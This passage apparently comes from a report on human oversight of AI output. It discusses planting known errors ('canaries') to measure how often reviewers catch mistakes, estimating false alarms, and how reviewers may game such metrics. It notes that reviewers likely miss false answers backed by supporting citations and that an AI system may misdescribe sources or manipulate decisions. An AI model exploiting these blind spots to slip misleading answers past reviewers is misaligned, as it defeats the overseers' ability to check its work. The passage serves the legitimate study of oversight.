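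The correction formula needs the reviewers' detection and false alarm rates, and planted errors are a practical way to measure the detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors, which they call canaries, into AI output and counting how many the overseer catches. After a run of misses, the overseer could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues do not report a trial, so there is no evidence here that the practice makes reviewers better, but planted errors did expose the differences between the CSIRO groups. The false alarm rate could be measured by including sound answers that experts have already verified and counting how many the reviewers wrongly flag.

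Planting errors in everyday work has an advantage over a laboratory test because it measures whether people open sources as well as how they judge them. At the rates used in the calculation, reviewers who opened a tenth of the sources would catch about eight of 100 planted faults. If the system also logged which sources they opened, the employer could see that they needed more time or a different workload, and that more training in reading sources would achieve little. Planting 20 faults adds only 11 minutes of review time if reviewers open all the sources involved. However, an organisation would have to combine several rounds to get a reliable rate, and it must remove every planted fault before anyone acts on the answers.

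Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. People also adapt to what their employer measures. Reviewers may open links without reading them if they know someone is counting, and may flag far too much if they fear missing a planted error.

If the planted errors all cite sources on obviously unrelated subjects, reviewers can score well and still miss a real decision that the system has misdescribed. A useful set would include misdescribed sources, missing qualifications, and false answers whose cited pages fully support them. Reviewers would probably do worst on the last kind, and a low score there would be a reason for the organisation not to rely on source checks to catch manipulation.
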